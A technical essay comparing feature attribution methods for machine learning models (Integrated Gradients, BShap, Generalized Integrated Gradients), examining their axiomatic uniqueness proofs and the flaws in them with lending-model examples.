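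Their argument for IG had two steps. First, they argued that only path methods satisfy efficiency, linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance. Implementation invariance requires networks that give the same output for every input to get the same attributions, even if they differ internally. It excludes some older methods that pass credit backwards through a network's layers, but IG and BShap satisfy it because they depend only on the model's inputs and outputs. Second, they argued that IG is the only path method that satisfies symmetry.

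Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that this second step covers only methods that follow a single path. BShap averages over n! paths and satisfies all the same axioms. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an explicand of (1, 3), IG gives the whole output of 1 to x₁, while BShap gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues called it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

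Their other reasons for preferring IG were practical. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so following even one of BShap's paths takes 10,000 runs of the network, while IG needs between 20 and 300. They also suspected that BShap's mixtures of baseline and explicand values could distort the results, because some of the mixtures would be very different from the training data. These are good reasons to use IG on images, but a lender whose model has three features can easily run all eight combinations.

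### Two gaps in the argument

The first step applied Friedman's theorem about costs to models, which need not meet its assumptions. Lundstrom and colleagues refuted this step with a non-monotone path, using the model x₁x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an explicand of (1, 0). The path goes from the baseline to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), then to (1, 0). It gives x₁ a share of 1 and x₂ a share of −1, although the output is 0 at both ends and x₂ has the same value at both. Every monotone path keeps x₂ at 0 and gives both features a share of 0, so no average over monotone paths can produce these shares.

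The same path can also give no credit to the only feature that changed. For the model x₁(1 − x₂), the output rises from 0 to 1 between the same two inputs. But x₁ changes while x₂ is 1, when x₁ has no effect on the output, so x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. According to the 2017 paper, efficiency rules this out, but Lundstrom and colleagues point out that it does so only for monotone paths.

Without further conditions, the shares can be arbitrarily large. If a path traces the unit square n times before going straight from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the shares for x₁x₂ are ½ + n and ½ − n.

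The second step has a different gap. Lerma and Lucas (2021) proved in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that symmetry forces a strictly monotone path to keep two features equal if they have the same baseline value and the same explicand value. If one feature got ahead for part of the path, the two would receive different attributions for some symmetric model whose output changes only along that part. But the axiom doesn't constrain features whose baseline or explicand values differ, so the path can bend when they do.

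Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give a simple example of such a path for features between 0 and 1:

γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

Along this path, two features that change by the same amount move together, as symmetry requires. But from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5), x₂ covers half its distance in the first sixteenth of the time. For the model x₁x₂, this path gives 0.4 to x₁ and 0.1 to x₂, while IG gives 0.25 to each. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also tried a stronger symmetry axiom that compares an input with its mirror image, but found other paths that satisfy it.

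Lerma and Lucas saw no reason to abandon the straight line, since it is the simplest path with the desired properties. Simplicity is a sensible reason to choose IG, but it is not among the 2017 axioms.

### Repairing the path theorem with positivity

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the first step by adding the axiom of non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no feature can get a negative share if moving any feature from its baseline value towards its explicand value never lowers the output. This is the positivity condition from Aumann and Shapley's definition, restated for models. It excludes the path around the square, which gave x₂ a share of −1 even though x₁x₂ never decreases between (0, 0) and (1, 0).

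They proved that a method for smooth models satisfies efficiency, linearity, the dummy axiom and positivity if and only if it is a weighted average over monotone paths. The proof converts a model into a cost function:

1. Shift each feature so that its baseline is 0, and reverse its direction if its explicand value is then negative.
2. Add a linear function steep enough that the output never falls as a feature rises.
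3. Apply Friedman's theorem to the sum, and then subtract the linear function's shares, which efficiency, linearity and the dummy axiom determine.

For example, −x₁x₂ falls as the features rise from 0 to 1, but adding x₁ + x₂ gives x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, which does not. IG gives each feature ½ for this new function. Subtracting the 1 that each feature gets for x₁ + x₂ leaves −½ each for −x₁x₂.

Positivity is hard to object to, but adding it only restores the family of methods that economists already had. For the cube (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), those methods can still give x₁ any share from 125 to 215. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether every method that satisfies the other three axioms is an average over paths that may also move backwards.

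### Demand monotonicity and proportionality

Sundararajan and Najmi proposed two uniqueness results, one for each method. Both use the four basic axioms and invariance to affine rescaling, usually called affine scale invariance. Each result then adds one deciding axiom:

- Demand monotonicity selects BShap. If the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature's explicand value must not lower its share.
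- Proportionality selects IG. If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the shares must be proportional to the features' explicand values.

(Their printed statements omit efficiency, but both results need it. Otherwise a method that gives every feature zero would satisfy the remaining axioms.)

IG violates demand monotonicity. Take min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and x₂ fixed at 1.

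| x₁ | Output | IG: x₁, x₂ | BShap: x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9, 0 | 0.45, 0.45 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Raising x₁ from 0.9 to 1.1 increases the output, yet x₁'s share under IG drops from 0.9 to 0. One can defend this result by saying that IG credits the limiting input, which is x₁ in the first row and x₂ in the second. But an applicant who earned a little more and saw the credit for income drop to zero would probably find that explanation odd.

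Sundararajan and Najmi also compare the methods on the minimum of two features, with an explicand of (5, 1). Their February 2020 preprint gives BShap's shares as 2.5 and −1.5, but by their own definition they are 0.5 each. The minimum is 0 whenever either feature is at its baseline of 0, so the output reaches 1 only when both features change. The printed numbers are the Shapley values of a different game, in which an absent feature drops out of the minimum instead of taking the value 0. In that game, x₁ alone gives 5, and adding x₂ lowers the result to 1. The preprint's comment that x₂ is "trying to decrease" the minimum fits that game but not BShap.

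BShap in turn violates proportionality. Suppose a lender subtracts one point for every $1,000 of total debt above $10,000, and an applicant owes $9,000 on a car and $3,000 on a credit card, for a penalty of 2 points. Neither debt alone exceeds $10,000, so with a baseline of no debt, BShap attributes 1 point to each. IG attributes 1.5 points to the car loan and 0.5 to the card, in proportion to the amounts owed.

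If the lender recorded the car loan as three loans of $3,000, BShap would attribute half a point to each of the four debts, so the car would account for 1.5 points. IG's shares for the car and the card would stay the same. The case for proportionality is strong here because the model's output doesn't depend on which debt a dollar belongs to.

Together with affine scale invariance, proportionality also applies to features of different kinds, because rescaling turns any weighted sum into a plain sum. One advantage is that, in logistic regression, IG gives the features the same relative shares whether the lender explains the log-odds of default or the probability, while BShap generally does not. The drawback is having to assume, as the economists' pricing theorem does, that dollars and years deserve equal credit when they have equal effects.

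Friedman and Moulin studied four further axioms for methods that satisfy linearity and the dummy axiom, and found that only three pairs of them are compatible. Scale invariance and demand monotonicity lead to the weighted averages over orders, which include BShap. Scale invariance and proportionality lead to the Aumann-Shapley method. Demand monotonicity and a cap on the shares of interchangeable goods lead to serial cost sharing.

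### How each axiom determines the path

A model with thresholds shows why demand monotonicity leads to BShap. Suppose a lender adds 10 points if an applicant earns more than $40,000 and has more than $10,000 in savings. The baseline is zero for both, and the applicant has $20,000 in savings. On any path, the feature that crosses its threshold last gets the 10 points. (A steep but smooth rise at each threshold gives nearly the same shares.)

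On the straight path, savings reach $10,000 halfway. If the applicant earns $50,000, income reaches $40,000 after 80% of the path, so income crosses its threshold last and gets the 10 points. If the applicant earns $100,000, income reaches $40,000 after 40% of the path, so savings cross their threshold last and income gets nothing.

Affine scale invariance makes the path the same shape for every applicant, apart from stretching. On any monotone path, a higher income can therefore only make income cross its threshold earlier, which can only lower its share. Demand monotonicity forbids that, so which feature crosses last must not depend on the thresholds or the applicant's values. This is possible only if one feature finishes changing before the other starts. Symmetry gives both orders the same weight, and the result is BShap.

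As in the Aumann-Shapley proof, the argument that proportionality determines IG uses powers of sums. Every polynomial is a linear combination of such powers, and once the features are rescaled, proportionality and efficiency determine how each power is divided among the features.

Sundararajan and Najmi think IG's results for the cube look "a bit more principled". They also note that proportionality forces the method to move smoothly from baseline to explicand. With a black image as the baseline, IG runs the network on dimmer versions of the picture, while BShap runs it on versions in which some pixels are black and the rest keep their original brightness. They consider BShap's images less realistic.

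### Whether the objection to the 2020 results also affects BShap

Sundararajan and Najmi derived their results from Friedman and Moulin's cost-sharing theorems. They used affine scale invariance and linearity to write any attribution problem as the difference between two cost-sharing problems, with the same shift and added linear function as in the proof above, and then applied the theorems to each problem.

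Lundstrom and colleagues object that those theorems cover only rules with non-negative shares, and that linearity and affine scale invariance don't guarantee non-negative shares. Their counterexample is a method for one-feature models that assigns the feature the baseline output minus the explicand output. For the model f(x) = x, with baseline 0 and explicand 1, the feature gets −1. The method satisfies both axioms, so the reduction is false as Sundararajan and Najmi state it.

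The counterexample gets the sign of the total wrong, which violates efficiency. It therefore refutes the reduction, but not a uniqueness claim that includes efficiency. Lundstrom and colleagues show that the reduction works once positivity is an axiom.

They discuss the objection in connection with IG, but it applies equally to the BShap result. Sundararajan and Najmi's proof uses the same reduction, so it has the same gap and can be repaired in the same way.

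Neither result needs positivity for polynomial models. For IG, the argument from powers of sums already fixes the shares. For BShap, demand monotonicity can replace positivity. Suppose x₁ is 0 in both the baseline and the explicand. Changing its unit so that all its values double leaves both inputs the same but halves a term such as x₁x₂. Affine scale invariance requires x₁'s share to stay the same, while linearity requires it to halve, so the share must be 0. By demand monotonicity, if the output never falls as x₁ rises, then raising x₁ from 0 can't make its share negative.

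Other smooth models are limits of polynomials, but the 2020 axioms do not require models close to each other to have shares close to each other. Positivity adds this requirement for both methods.

### The 2025 characterizations

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's four characterizations of IG replace the flawed 2017 theorem. Each uses different axioms, and each excludes BShap for a different reason.

| Deciding condition | Other conditions | Why BShap fails |
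|---|---|---|
| The method follows a single monotone path | Symmetry, affine scale invariance | It averages over many paths |
| Proportionality | Efficiency, linearity, positivity, affine scale invariance | It gives the car loan and the card equal shares |
| Symmetric monotonicity | Efficiency, linearity, dummy | It can give two features different credit per unit when their units have equal effects |
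| Shares of a product of powers are proportional to the exponents | Continuity under Taylor approximation | It divides such products equally |

The first characterization closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found. If every feature goes from 0 to 1, symmetry requires a single path to follow the diagonal. Affine scale invariance then extends this result to any other pair of inputs, making the path the straight line between them. This second axiom excludes the bent path with the exponents because changing a feature's unit would change the exponent. BShap also satisfies both axioms, so only the requirement of a single path excludes it.

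Symmetric monotonicity compares features by their share per unit of change. If one model's output never rises faster with feature i than another model's output rises with feature j, then i's share per unit in the first model must not exceed j's in the second. The cube's derivatives with respect to its two features are always equal, so at (5, 1) the features' shares per unit must be equal too. IG gives both features 36 per unit, but BShap violates the axiom by giving 34 to x₁ and 46 to x₂.

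The proof works by matching derivatives. The derivative of x₁x₂² with respect to x₁ equals the derivative of x₂³/3 with respect to x₂, since both are x₂². In the model x₂³/3 with a zero baseline, the dummy axiom and efficiency require that x₂ get the whole output, or x₂²/3 per unit of x₂. So in the model x₁x₂², x₁ must also get x₂²/3 per unit of x₁, for a total of x₁x₂²/3, which is one third of the output. With higher powers, the proof repeats this step until only one feature is left.

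BShap satisfies the ordinary form of monotonicity, which compares the same feature in two models. The comparison between different features is what singles out one method, and it again requires a change of one dollar and a change of one year to receive equal credit if they have equal effects.

For the characterization based on exponents, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the model x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an explicand of (2, 2), which gives an output of 2¹⁰¹. IG attributes 100/101 of the output to x₁ and 1/101 to x₂, because x₁ appears 100 times in the product and x₂ only once. BShap divides the output equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive and IG's division equitable. But the output is 0 if either feature stays at its baseline, so an equal split is reasonable for someone who wants to know which changes were necessary.

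The continuity condition is meant to extend the rule about exponents to other models. A Taylor approximation is a polynomial that matches the model's derivatives at the baseline up to some order. The condition requires the polynomials' shares to approach the model's shares as the order increases. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn assume that the polynomials always converge to an analytic model, but this is false for many networks. For the logistic function with a baseline log-odds of 0, they converge only at log-odds between −π and π. If the explicand's log-odds are 4, IG fails the condition. The characterization is therefore correct only for models whose Taylor series converges throughout the region between baseline and explicand.

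Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best attribution method, and they concede that proportionality seems more natural for costs than for models. In their view, the deciding axioms indicate when IG is preferable.

### Dependence on the scale of measurement

Affine scale invariance covers conversions such as Fahrenheit to Celsius, but not nonlinear changes of scale such as taking a square root or a logarithm, which can change IG's shares. For the model x₁x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an explicand of (1, 1), IG gives each feature ½. If the model takes u = √x₁ as its input instead of x₁, its formula becomes u²x₂, and the baseline and explicand stay the same. IG now gives ⅔ to u and ⅓ to x₂, although the model's outputs are unchanged. BShap gives ½ to each feature on both scales, because a change of scale does not affect the corner values.

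The scale also accounts for the 100 to 1 split of x₁¹⁰⁰x₂. If the input is u = x₁¹⁰⁰ instead of x₁, the model is ux₂, and IG divides the output equally between u and x₂.

A lender could face this choice with debt, since analysts often use the logarithm of dollar amounts. In the loan formula, whose joint term is 40ab², debt rises from $5,000 to $20,000. The halfway point is $12,500 on a dollar scale but $10,000 on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling is an equal step.

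| Method | Scale for debt | Income | Debt | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | dollars | 73.3 | 76.7 | 10 |
| IG | logarithm of dollars | 69.3 | 80.7 | 10 |
| BShap | either | 80 | 70 | 10 |

On the logarithmic scale, debt stays fairly low for most of the path, so the income change has a smaller joint effect with debt and income gets less credit.

Rescaling the features can make any smooth path straight, as long as every feature that changes keeps moving towards its explicand value. The lender can do this by measuring each feature by how much of the path is complete when the feature reaches a given value. For the cube at (5, 1), such scales can give x₁ any share strictly between 125 and 215. The axioms that single out IG therefore leave almost the whole range open unless the features already have a natural scale. Dollars are a natural scale for adding up debts, but it is less clear whether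 a model's income feature should be in dollars or log dollars.

A related problem arises inside neural networks, where the axes that describe a layer's activity are partly arbitrary. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes an axiom for this case in its post *Interpretability*. Suppose the axes are rotated so that one points along the layer's activity vector. With a baseline of zero, only the coordinate on that axis differs from the baseline, and the axiom gives it all the credit. Apollo Research argues that only IG satisfies both this axiom and those of the 2017 paper, because a bent path would leave the axis and could give credit to other coordinates.

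This argument uses Friedman's theorem, so it also requires positivity, and it assumes that a method follows the same path through input space whichever axes are used. BShap recalculated in the rotated coordinates also gives all the credit to the one active coordinate, because the others stay at their baseline of zero. The axiom has little appeal for a loan model's inputs, since a rotated axis would mix dollars with years.

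Not everyone accepts the straight line even when the scale is fixed. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) argues that it can lead to flawed attributions and replaces it with a geodesic, the shortest path in a curved geometry that depends on the model. But the sum of two models generally has a different geodesic from either of them, so a method that follows geodesics can violate linearity.

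## Trees, ReLU networks and other models that are not smooth

The proofs that single out IG assume that the model has derivatives everywhere, but many models that people want to explain do not. Many neural networks contain ReLU units, which turn negative inputs into 0 and leave positive inputs unchanged. The output of such a network never jumps, but it has kinks where its slope changes abruptly. Decision trees are even less smooth, because a tree sorts applicants by thresholds, such as an income of $42,000, and its output can jump when a feature crosses one. Kinks and jumps are not a problem for BShap, which needs only the corner values. IG adds up derivatives along a line, so it can fail when the line meets a kink or a jump.

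### Kinks in neural networks

The function max(x₁, x₂) can be written as a small ReLU network, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂. It has a kink wherever x₁ = x₂. The straight line from (0, 0) to (5, 1) touches that kink only at its starting point. Everywhere else on the line, x₁ is larger, so the derivative is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and IG attributes 5 to x₁ and 0 to x₂.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that these shares are the limit of IG's shares for smooth models. They replace each ReLU with the softplus function

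s(z) = ln(1 + e^(αz)) / α

which rounds off the kink, and follows it more closely as α grows. With α = 10, IG gives 4.91 to x₁ and 0.02 to x₂, and the shares approach 5 and 0 as α increases. The result covers networks built from ReLU units and analytic layers, whose functions have a convergent Taylor series around every point. Away from the kinks, the derivatives of the smooth versions approach those of the network. They also stay bounded, so their averages along the line converge too.

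The result requires that the part of the straight line lying on kinks have zero length. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues set a weaker condition, that the points where the derivatives are undefined or discontinuous take up no volume in the input space. ReLU networks meet this condition, but a straight line has no volume either, so it can lie entirely within a kink. For example, the partial derivatives of max(x₁, x₂) don't exist at any point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so IG is undefined for that path.

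Taking the softplus limit anyway violates implementation invariance, because the shares then depend on how the network is written. On the diagonal, softplus has a slope of ½, so each feature gets half if the function is written as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂. Applying ReLU twice has the same effect as applying it once, so ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂)) + x₂ is the same function. But when softplus replaces both ReLUs, the outer one receives a small positive number instead of 0, and its slope there is ⅔. The combined slope is ⅔ × ½ = ⅓, so the limit gives ⅓ to x₁ and ⅔ to x₂.

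Software for computing derivatives usually sets ReLU's slope to 0 when its input is 0, which hides the difficulty. Under that convention, x₂ gets all the credit with the original formula, but x₁ gets it all with the equivalent formula ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁.

By symmetry, each feature should instead get ½, because the two play the same role and have equal values. Mertens's value for games with kinks gives the same split. A ReLU network whose other layers are linear computes a piecewise linear function, and Haimanko's uniqueness theorem covers cost functions of that kind. The axioms can therefore still apply to a network with a kink along the path, but the IG formula no longer gives the attribution they determine.

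If the explicand is drawn from a continuous distribution, the chance that the line from a fixed baseline runs along a kink is zero. But this is a real possibility when features often take equal values. For example, if a network takes the maximum of two neighbouring pixels and the baseline is a black image, the whole path lies on the kink whenever the two pixels are equally bright.

Paths close to a kink cause a milder problem. For max(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0), IG gives all the credit to x₁ at (1.01, 1) and all of it to x₂ at (1, 1.01). Lundstrom and colleagues prove that IG can be this sensitive for networks with ReLU or max units. If a model's derivatives change only gradually, there is a fixed limit on how fast IG's attributions can change with the explicand.

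Where IG does exist, three of the four 2025 characterizations carry over to ReLU networks. The fourth, based on exponents, does not because it relies on Taylor series. For two of the three, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove the result using smooth models that approximate the network. They construct a sequence of smooth models whose derivatives for a given feature approach the network's from below. By positivity, the feature's share for the network must be at least as large as its IG shares for those models. A second sequence approaches from above and gives the opposite bound, so the feature's share must equal its IG share for the network.

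### A jump at one threshold

The output of a decision tree is constant between thresholds, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist. IG would therefore give every feature in a tree an attribution of zero, even if the prediction changed a great deal.

Merrill and colleagues at ZestFinance, later called Zest AI, proposed Generalized Integrated Gradients (GIG) in 2019 to fill this gap. Their problem was a practical one. A lender may combine trees with a neural network, then convert the combined score into a rank among all applicants to approve a fixed percentage of them. The resulting function has both smooth stretches and jumps. The company also had a commercial interest in the method. The 2019 paper cites two of the company's patent applications, and its chief technology officer wrote in *Introducing Generalized Integrated Gradients (GIG)* (Budzik, 2020)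 that GIG makes complex ensembles "safe to use in applications like credit risk underwriting".

GIG follows the same straight line as IG. It finds every point where a feature reaches a threshold, integrates the derivatives between those points, and then divides up the jumps. If only one feature reaches a threshold at a given point, that feature gets the whole jump.

Suppose a lender subtracts points in proportion to the rise in debt, with 40 points for the full rise from the baseline's $5,000 to the applicant's $20,000. The lender doubles the deduction for anyone who earns less than $42,000. Income falls from the baseline's $50,000 to the applicant's $30,000, so it crosses the threshold 40% of the way along the path, when debt is $11,000.

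| Part of the path | Points lost | Feature credited |
|---|---|---|
| Before income reaches $42,000 | 16 | debt |
| As income crosses $42,000 | 16 | income |
| After the crossing | 48 | debt |

GIG gives 64 of the 80 points to debt and 16 to income. IG alone would account for the 64 points but not the jump. BShap gives 60 to debt and 20 to income, because it averages the effect of the doubling at no extra debt and at the full amount.

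Merrill and colleagues justify the rule for single thresholds by replacing the jump with a steep ramp that depends only on the thresholded feature. IG credits that feature with the whole rise, regardless of how steep the ramp is or which path crosses it.

TreeIG, a Python package on PyPI, applies the same idea to tree ensembles. It assigns each jump to the feature on which the tree splits and adds up the results over the trees. IG has to approximate an integral for a neural network, but for trees the calculation is a finite sum, so the shares add up to the change in the prediction, apart from rounding error.

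### Several thresholds at once

Ramps don't determine a unique attribution if two features reach their thresholds at the same point on the path. Suppose a model outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ both exceed 0.5, and 0 otherwise, and the path runs straight from (0, 0) to (1, 1). If both ramps rise together around 0.5, each feature gets half the credit. If the ramp for x₁ starts just after the ramp for x₂ has ended, x₁ gets all of it. Both versions approach the same model as the ramps get narrower. The softplus limit was ambiguous for a similar reason, since different smooth models can approach the same kink.

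GIG resolves the tie with a small Shapley game. The players are the k features that reach thresholds at that point. The worth of a group is the model's output just past the thresholds of the group's members and just before those of the other players, measured relative to the output before any threshold. There are 2ᵏ such cells around the point. With two features, the rule is

share of x₁ = ½ [f(+, −) − f(−, −)] + ½ [f(+, +) − f(−, +)]

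where + means just past a feature's threshold and − means just before it. In the example, only f(+, +) equals 1 and the other three outputs are 0, so each feature gets ½.

This calculation takes little compute even when a credit model has hundreds or thousands of features, because few of them reach thresholds together. Merrill and colleagues report that typically no more than a few crossings in a thousand involved more than one feature, so in their data GIG almost always attributed a jump to one feature and rarely used the Shapley weights.

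### The axioms and the uniqueness theorem

Merrill and colleagues call GIG "the only correct method" for explaining models of mixed type, given their axioms. The axioms are efficiency, linearity, dummy, symmetry and four others:

- Strong symmetry: if one model is the same as another with the roles of two features swapped, the first feature's share in one model equals the second feature's share in the other, provided the model is continuous between the two inputs.
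- Insensitivity to remote change: changing the model away from the path doesn't affect the shares.
- Insensitivity to constant variables: a feature with the same value in the baseline and the explicand gets zero.
- Reflexivity: exchanging the baseline and the explicand reverses the sign of every share. Its main use is to settle cases in which one of the two inputs lies exactly on a threshold.

The theorem covers models that are continuous except for jumps at thresholds on single features. It states that exactly one way of dividing the jumps, added to the integrals between them, satisfies all the axioms. The proof has four steps:

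1. Cut the path into pieces with at most one crossing point each. Insensitivity to remote change allows each piece to be treated separately.
2. Show that only features that reach a threshold at a crossing point can share in the jump there.
3. Write the jump as a sum of simple models, each equal to 1 in one cell around the point and 0 elsewhere. By symmetry, the cell past all k thresholds gives each feature 1/k. Linearity then determines the other cells. For example, the model that is 1 past x₁'s threshold but before x₂'s equals a jump in x₁ alone minus the model for the cell past both. It gives x₁ a share of 1 − ½ = ½ and x₂ a share of 0 − ½ = −½.
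4. Between the jumps, use the uniqueness of IG.

Step 3 ends with exactly the Shapley weights. Merrill and colleagues comment that this was inevitable, since Shapley's axioms allow no others.

### Where the theorem fails

No method satisfies these axioms as Merrill and colleagues printed them. Their symmetry axiom requires two features to get equal shares whenever swapping them leaves the model unchanged, even if the features have different values. Swapping the features leaves the model x₁ + x₂ unchanged, and its output rises by 6 from (0, 0) to (5, 1), so each feature must get 3. But the model is also the sum of a model that uses only x₁ and one that uses only x₂, so linearity, dummy and efficiency require shares of 5 and 1. GIG gives 5 and 1, so it violates the symmetry axiom. Strong symmetry has the same fault, because the two models it compares can be identical. Ward and colleagues, all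 three of whom had worked on GIG, repeated this version of symmetry in 2020.

The fix is to apply symmetry only when the two features have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the explicand, as in the 2017 paper on IG. Strong symmetry requires swapping the features' values in both the baseline and the explicand, along with their roles in the model, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn do. The share of x₁ at (5, 1) must then equal the share of x₂ at (1, 5), and both are 5.

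The weaker axiom is not enough to prove all of step 3. Suppose the path runs from (0, 0) to (5, 1) and the thresholds are 2.5 and 0.5. Both features reach their thresholds halfway along the path, but x₁ changes five times as fast as x₂, so symmetry doesn't apply. The repaired axioms would allow a rule that gives x₁ the whole jump because it changes by more. Affine scale invariance rules this out, because dividing x₁ by 5 makes the two features' values and thresholds equal, and symmetry then requires each to get half.

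The axiom about remote change has a different weakness. Merrill and colleagues define an attribution method by the model and two inputs, but this axiom also refers to a path between the inputs. They must choose that path before the axiom has any meaning, and they choose the straight line because IG uses it. With symmetry repaired, BShap satisfies every other axiom on the list, as well as affine scale invariance, so excluding it depends entirely on the premise that only outputs near the straight line matter. People who argue for BShap from Shapley's theorem make a similar assumption when they let a method use only the corner values.

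Step 4 also relies on a result that is false as stated, the 2017 claim that only the straight path satisfies symmetry, which Lerma and Lucas refuted. Adding positivity fixes this step too, because it rules out everything except averages over monotone paths. Insensitivity to changes away from the straight line then rules out every path except that line.

These repairs appear to be enough for models that are differentiable between their thresholds, if neither input lies on a threshold. They don't cover every continuous function, though Merrill and colleagues include all of these in their list of suitable models. For example, max(x₁, x₂) is continuous, but the integral of its gradient along the diagonal doesn't exist.

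Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't extend to thresholds on combinations of features. Suppose the lender from the previous section, who penalised total debt above $10,000, instead took off both points at once when the total passed that limit. Neither the car loan nor the card has a threshold of its own. A steep ramp in the total would still give the car loan 1.5 points and the card 0.5, but GIG's theorem does not establish that split.

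### A model with two thresholds

Suppose a model outputs 1 if x₁ exceeds a and x₂ exceeds b, and 0 otherwise, where the thresholds a and b lie between 0 and 1. The baseline is (0, 0) and the explicand is (1, 1). The lender's bonus in the previous section, for people with enough income and enough savings, was such a model.

Along the straight line, the features rise together. The output changes once both have crossed their thresholds, and GIG attributes the whole change to the one that crosses last. Interventional Shapley with this baseline uses only the output values at the corners, which are 0, 0, 0 and 1 whatever a and b are.

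| Thresholds | GIG: x₁, x₂ | Interventional Shapley: x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.4, b = 0.6 | 0, 1 | ½, ½ |
| a = 0.6, b = 0.4 | 1, 0 | ½, ½ |
| a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

IG and BShap differ just as sharply on the minimum of two features. With thresholds, IG gives one feature all the credit even when the thresholds almost coincide. If a is 0.50 and b is 0.51, that feature is x₂. If retraining the model moves a to 0.52, it is x₁, although the two models' outputs differ only in a thin strip of inputs.

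The two methods again differ in the size of the players. If the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.6 and each feature's change is cut into equal units, x₂'s Shapley share is 0.5 with one unit per feature, 0.68 with 10, 0.92 with 100, and almost exactly 1 with 1,000. GIG gives x₂ a share of 1. When a = b, the Shapley shares have no common limit if the units can have different sizes, because this is the game that requires the same percentage of two different measures. GIG's equal split in that case comes from symmetry.

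One defense of GIG is that x₂ was the last feature to meet its requirement as the two improved together. That makes sense if being 40% of the way from the baseline means something comparable for both features, which isn't obvious for income and savings. Interventional Shapley avoids the comparison, and its equal split reflects that both conditions were necessary. But the split would still be equal if savings had only just met its requirement and income had exceeded its own many times over.

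### Whether GIG recovers Shapley values

GIG does not always give the correct Shapley values for atomic games modelled by decision trees, as the table shows. Ward and colleagues claim that it does, because it divides jumps by Shapley's formula. But GIG applies the formula to the cells around one point of the path, while the Shapley value of the atomic game uses the corners of the whole box. The two calculations are sure to agree if all the features cross their thresholds together, because the cells then match the corners. If the features cross at different times, GIG can assign the whole attribution to one of them.

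Suppose x₁ records whether an applicant has a guarantor and x₂ whether the applicant has a permanent job, each coded as 0 or 1. A tree needs a threshold between 0 and 1 for each feature, and any such threshold sorts real applicants the same way. Many programs use the midpoint, and GIG then gives the Shapley value. With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, GIG attributes everything to the job. Two trees that give the same output for every possible applicant can therefore get different explanations.

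Some forests do have such thresholds. In extremely randomized trees, which Merrill and colleagues use in one experiment, the thresholds are chosen at random. In a single tree with the structure above, either feature could get all the credit. The order of crossing is random, so the average over many such trees approaches an equal split.

The software published by Ward and colleagues traces the straight line through a tree and records each split it crosses, but they note that this version doesn't handle several thresholds at one point. Midpoint thresholds create such ties, and they are also the case in which GIG is certain to equal the Shapley value for yes-or-no features. Ward and colleagues outline an extension that follows both branches at a tie. With k tied features it would have to process 2ᵏ cells, so they suggest sampling when k is large. If all of a model's features are yes-or-no and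 all the thresholds are midpoints, every feature that differs from the baseline is part of the same tie, and GIG loses its computational advantage over interventional Shapley.

### The experiments with GIG

Merrill and colleagues tested GIG on three datasets. The first had 20,000 points in two crescent shapes, with a third feature added to the two coordinates. They trained one tree ensemble with pure noise as the third feature, one with a mixture of noise and the correct answer, and one with the correct answer. GIG gave the third feature essentially none of the credit in the first case, some in the second and all of it in the third. This is a useful check that the program works, but it doesn't distinguish GIG from interventional Shapley, which also gives no credit to features that a model ignores and all the credit to a feature if the model uses no others.

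In the second experiment, a tree ensemble classified points by which of two overlapping ovals they came from. Merrill and colleagues compared GIG with TreeExplainer, the SHAP algorithm for trees, and found that GIG's attributions separated the two ovals and their overlap more clearly. They count this as an advantage, but clear class separation isn't one of their axioms, and the difference may come from how TreeExplainer treats absent features rather than from the path. Ward and colleagues later cited the same example as a case in which path methods averaged over many baselines come close to Shapley values.

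In the third experiment, Merrill and colleagues used forest cover data to train a neural network and a forest of 100 extremely randomized trees, which they combined in four ensembles. GIG produced attributions for all of these models, which shows that it can run on models that mix trees and networks. Converting the network's scores to ranks moved vertical distance to water from ninth place to fifth among the features, so the ranking of features depends on the choice of output. The experiment can't show that the attributions were right, because there was no known correct attribution to compare them with.

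It also doesn't show that mixed models need GIG. Merrill and colleagues object that SHAP's methods for such models assume independent features, but interventional Shapley doesn't need that assumption. It can explain the same ensembles, including their conversion to ranks, although with many features it has to sample the combinations of baseline and explicand values.

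## Whether a model's features are indivisible players

Ward and colleagues prefer GIG's straight line to the edge paths of interventional Shapley, and one of their reasons is that Shapley's theorem concerns the wrong kind of player. They make the case in a few sentences, which contain five steps:

1. In an atomic game, part of a player makes no sense. Nobody can add half a footballer to a team.
2. Most machine learning models are different, because their variables take continuous values.
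3. Interventional Shapley allows only changes that take one feature all the way from its baseline value to its explicand value.
4. When features are continuous, nothing makes these all-or-nothing changes special.
5. So the axioms that make interventional Shapley unique are irrelevant to most applications.

They reach the same conclusion about the axioms that single out the straight line, so this argument doesn't favour GIG. They recommend GIG because its path usually stays closer to the data.

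Step 5 is a stronger claim than the earlier steps support. Shapley's theorem still applies to the corner values when features are continuous, and IG satisfies the four basic axioms too, but continuity casts doubt on the premise that only the corner values matter.

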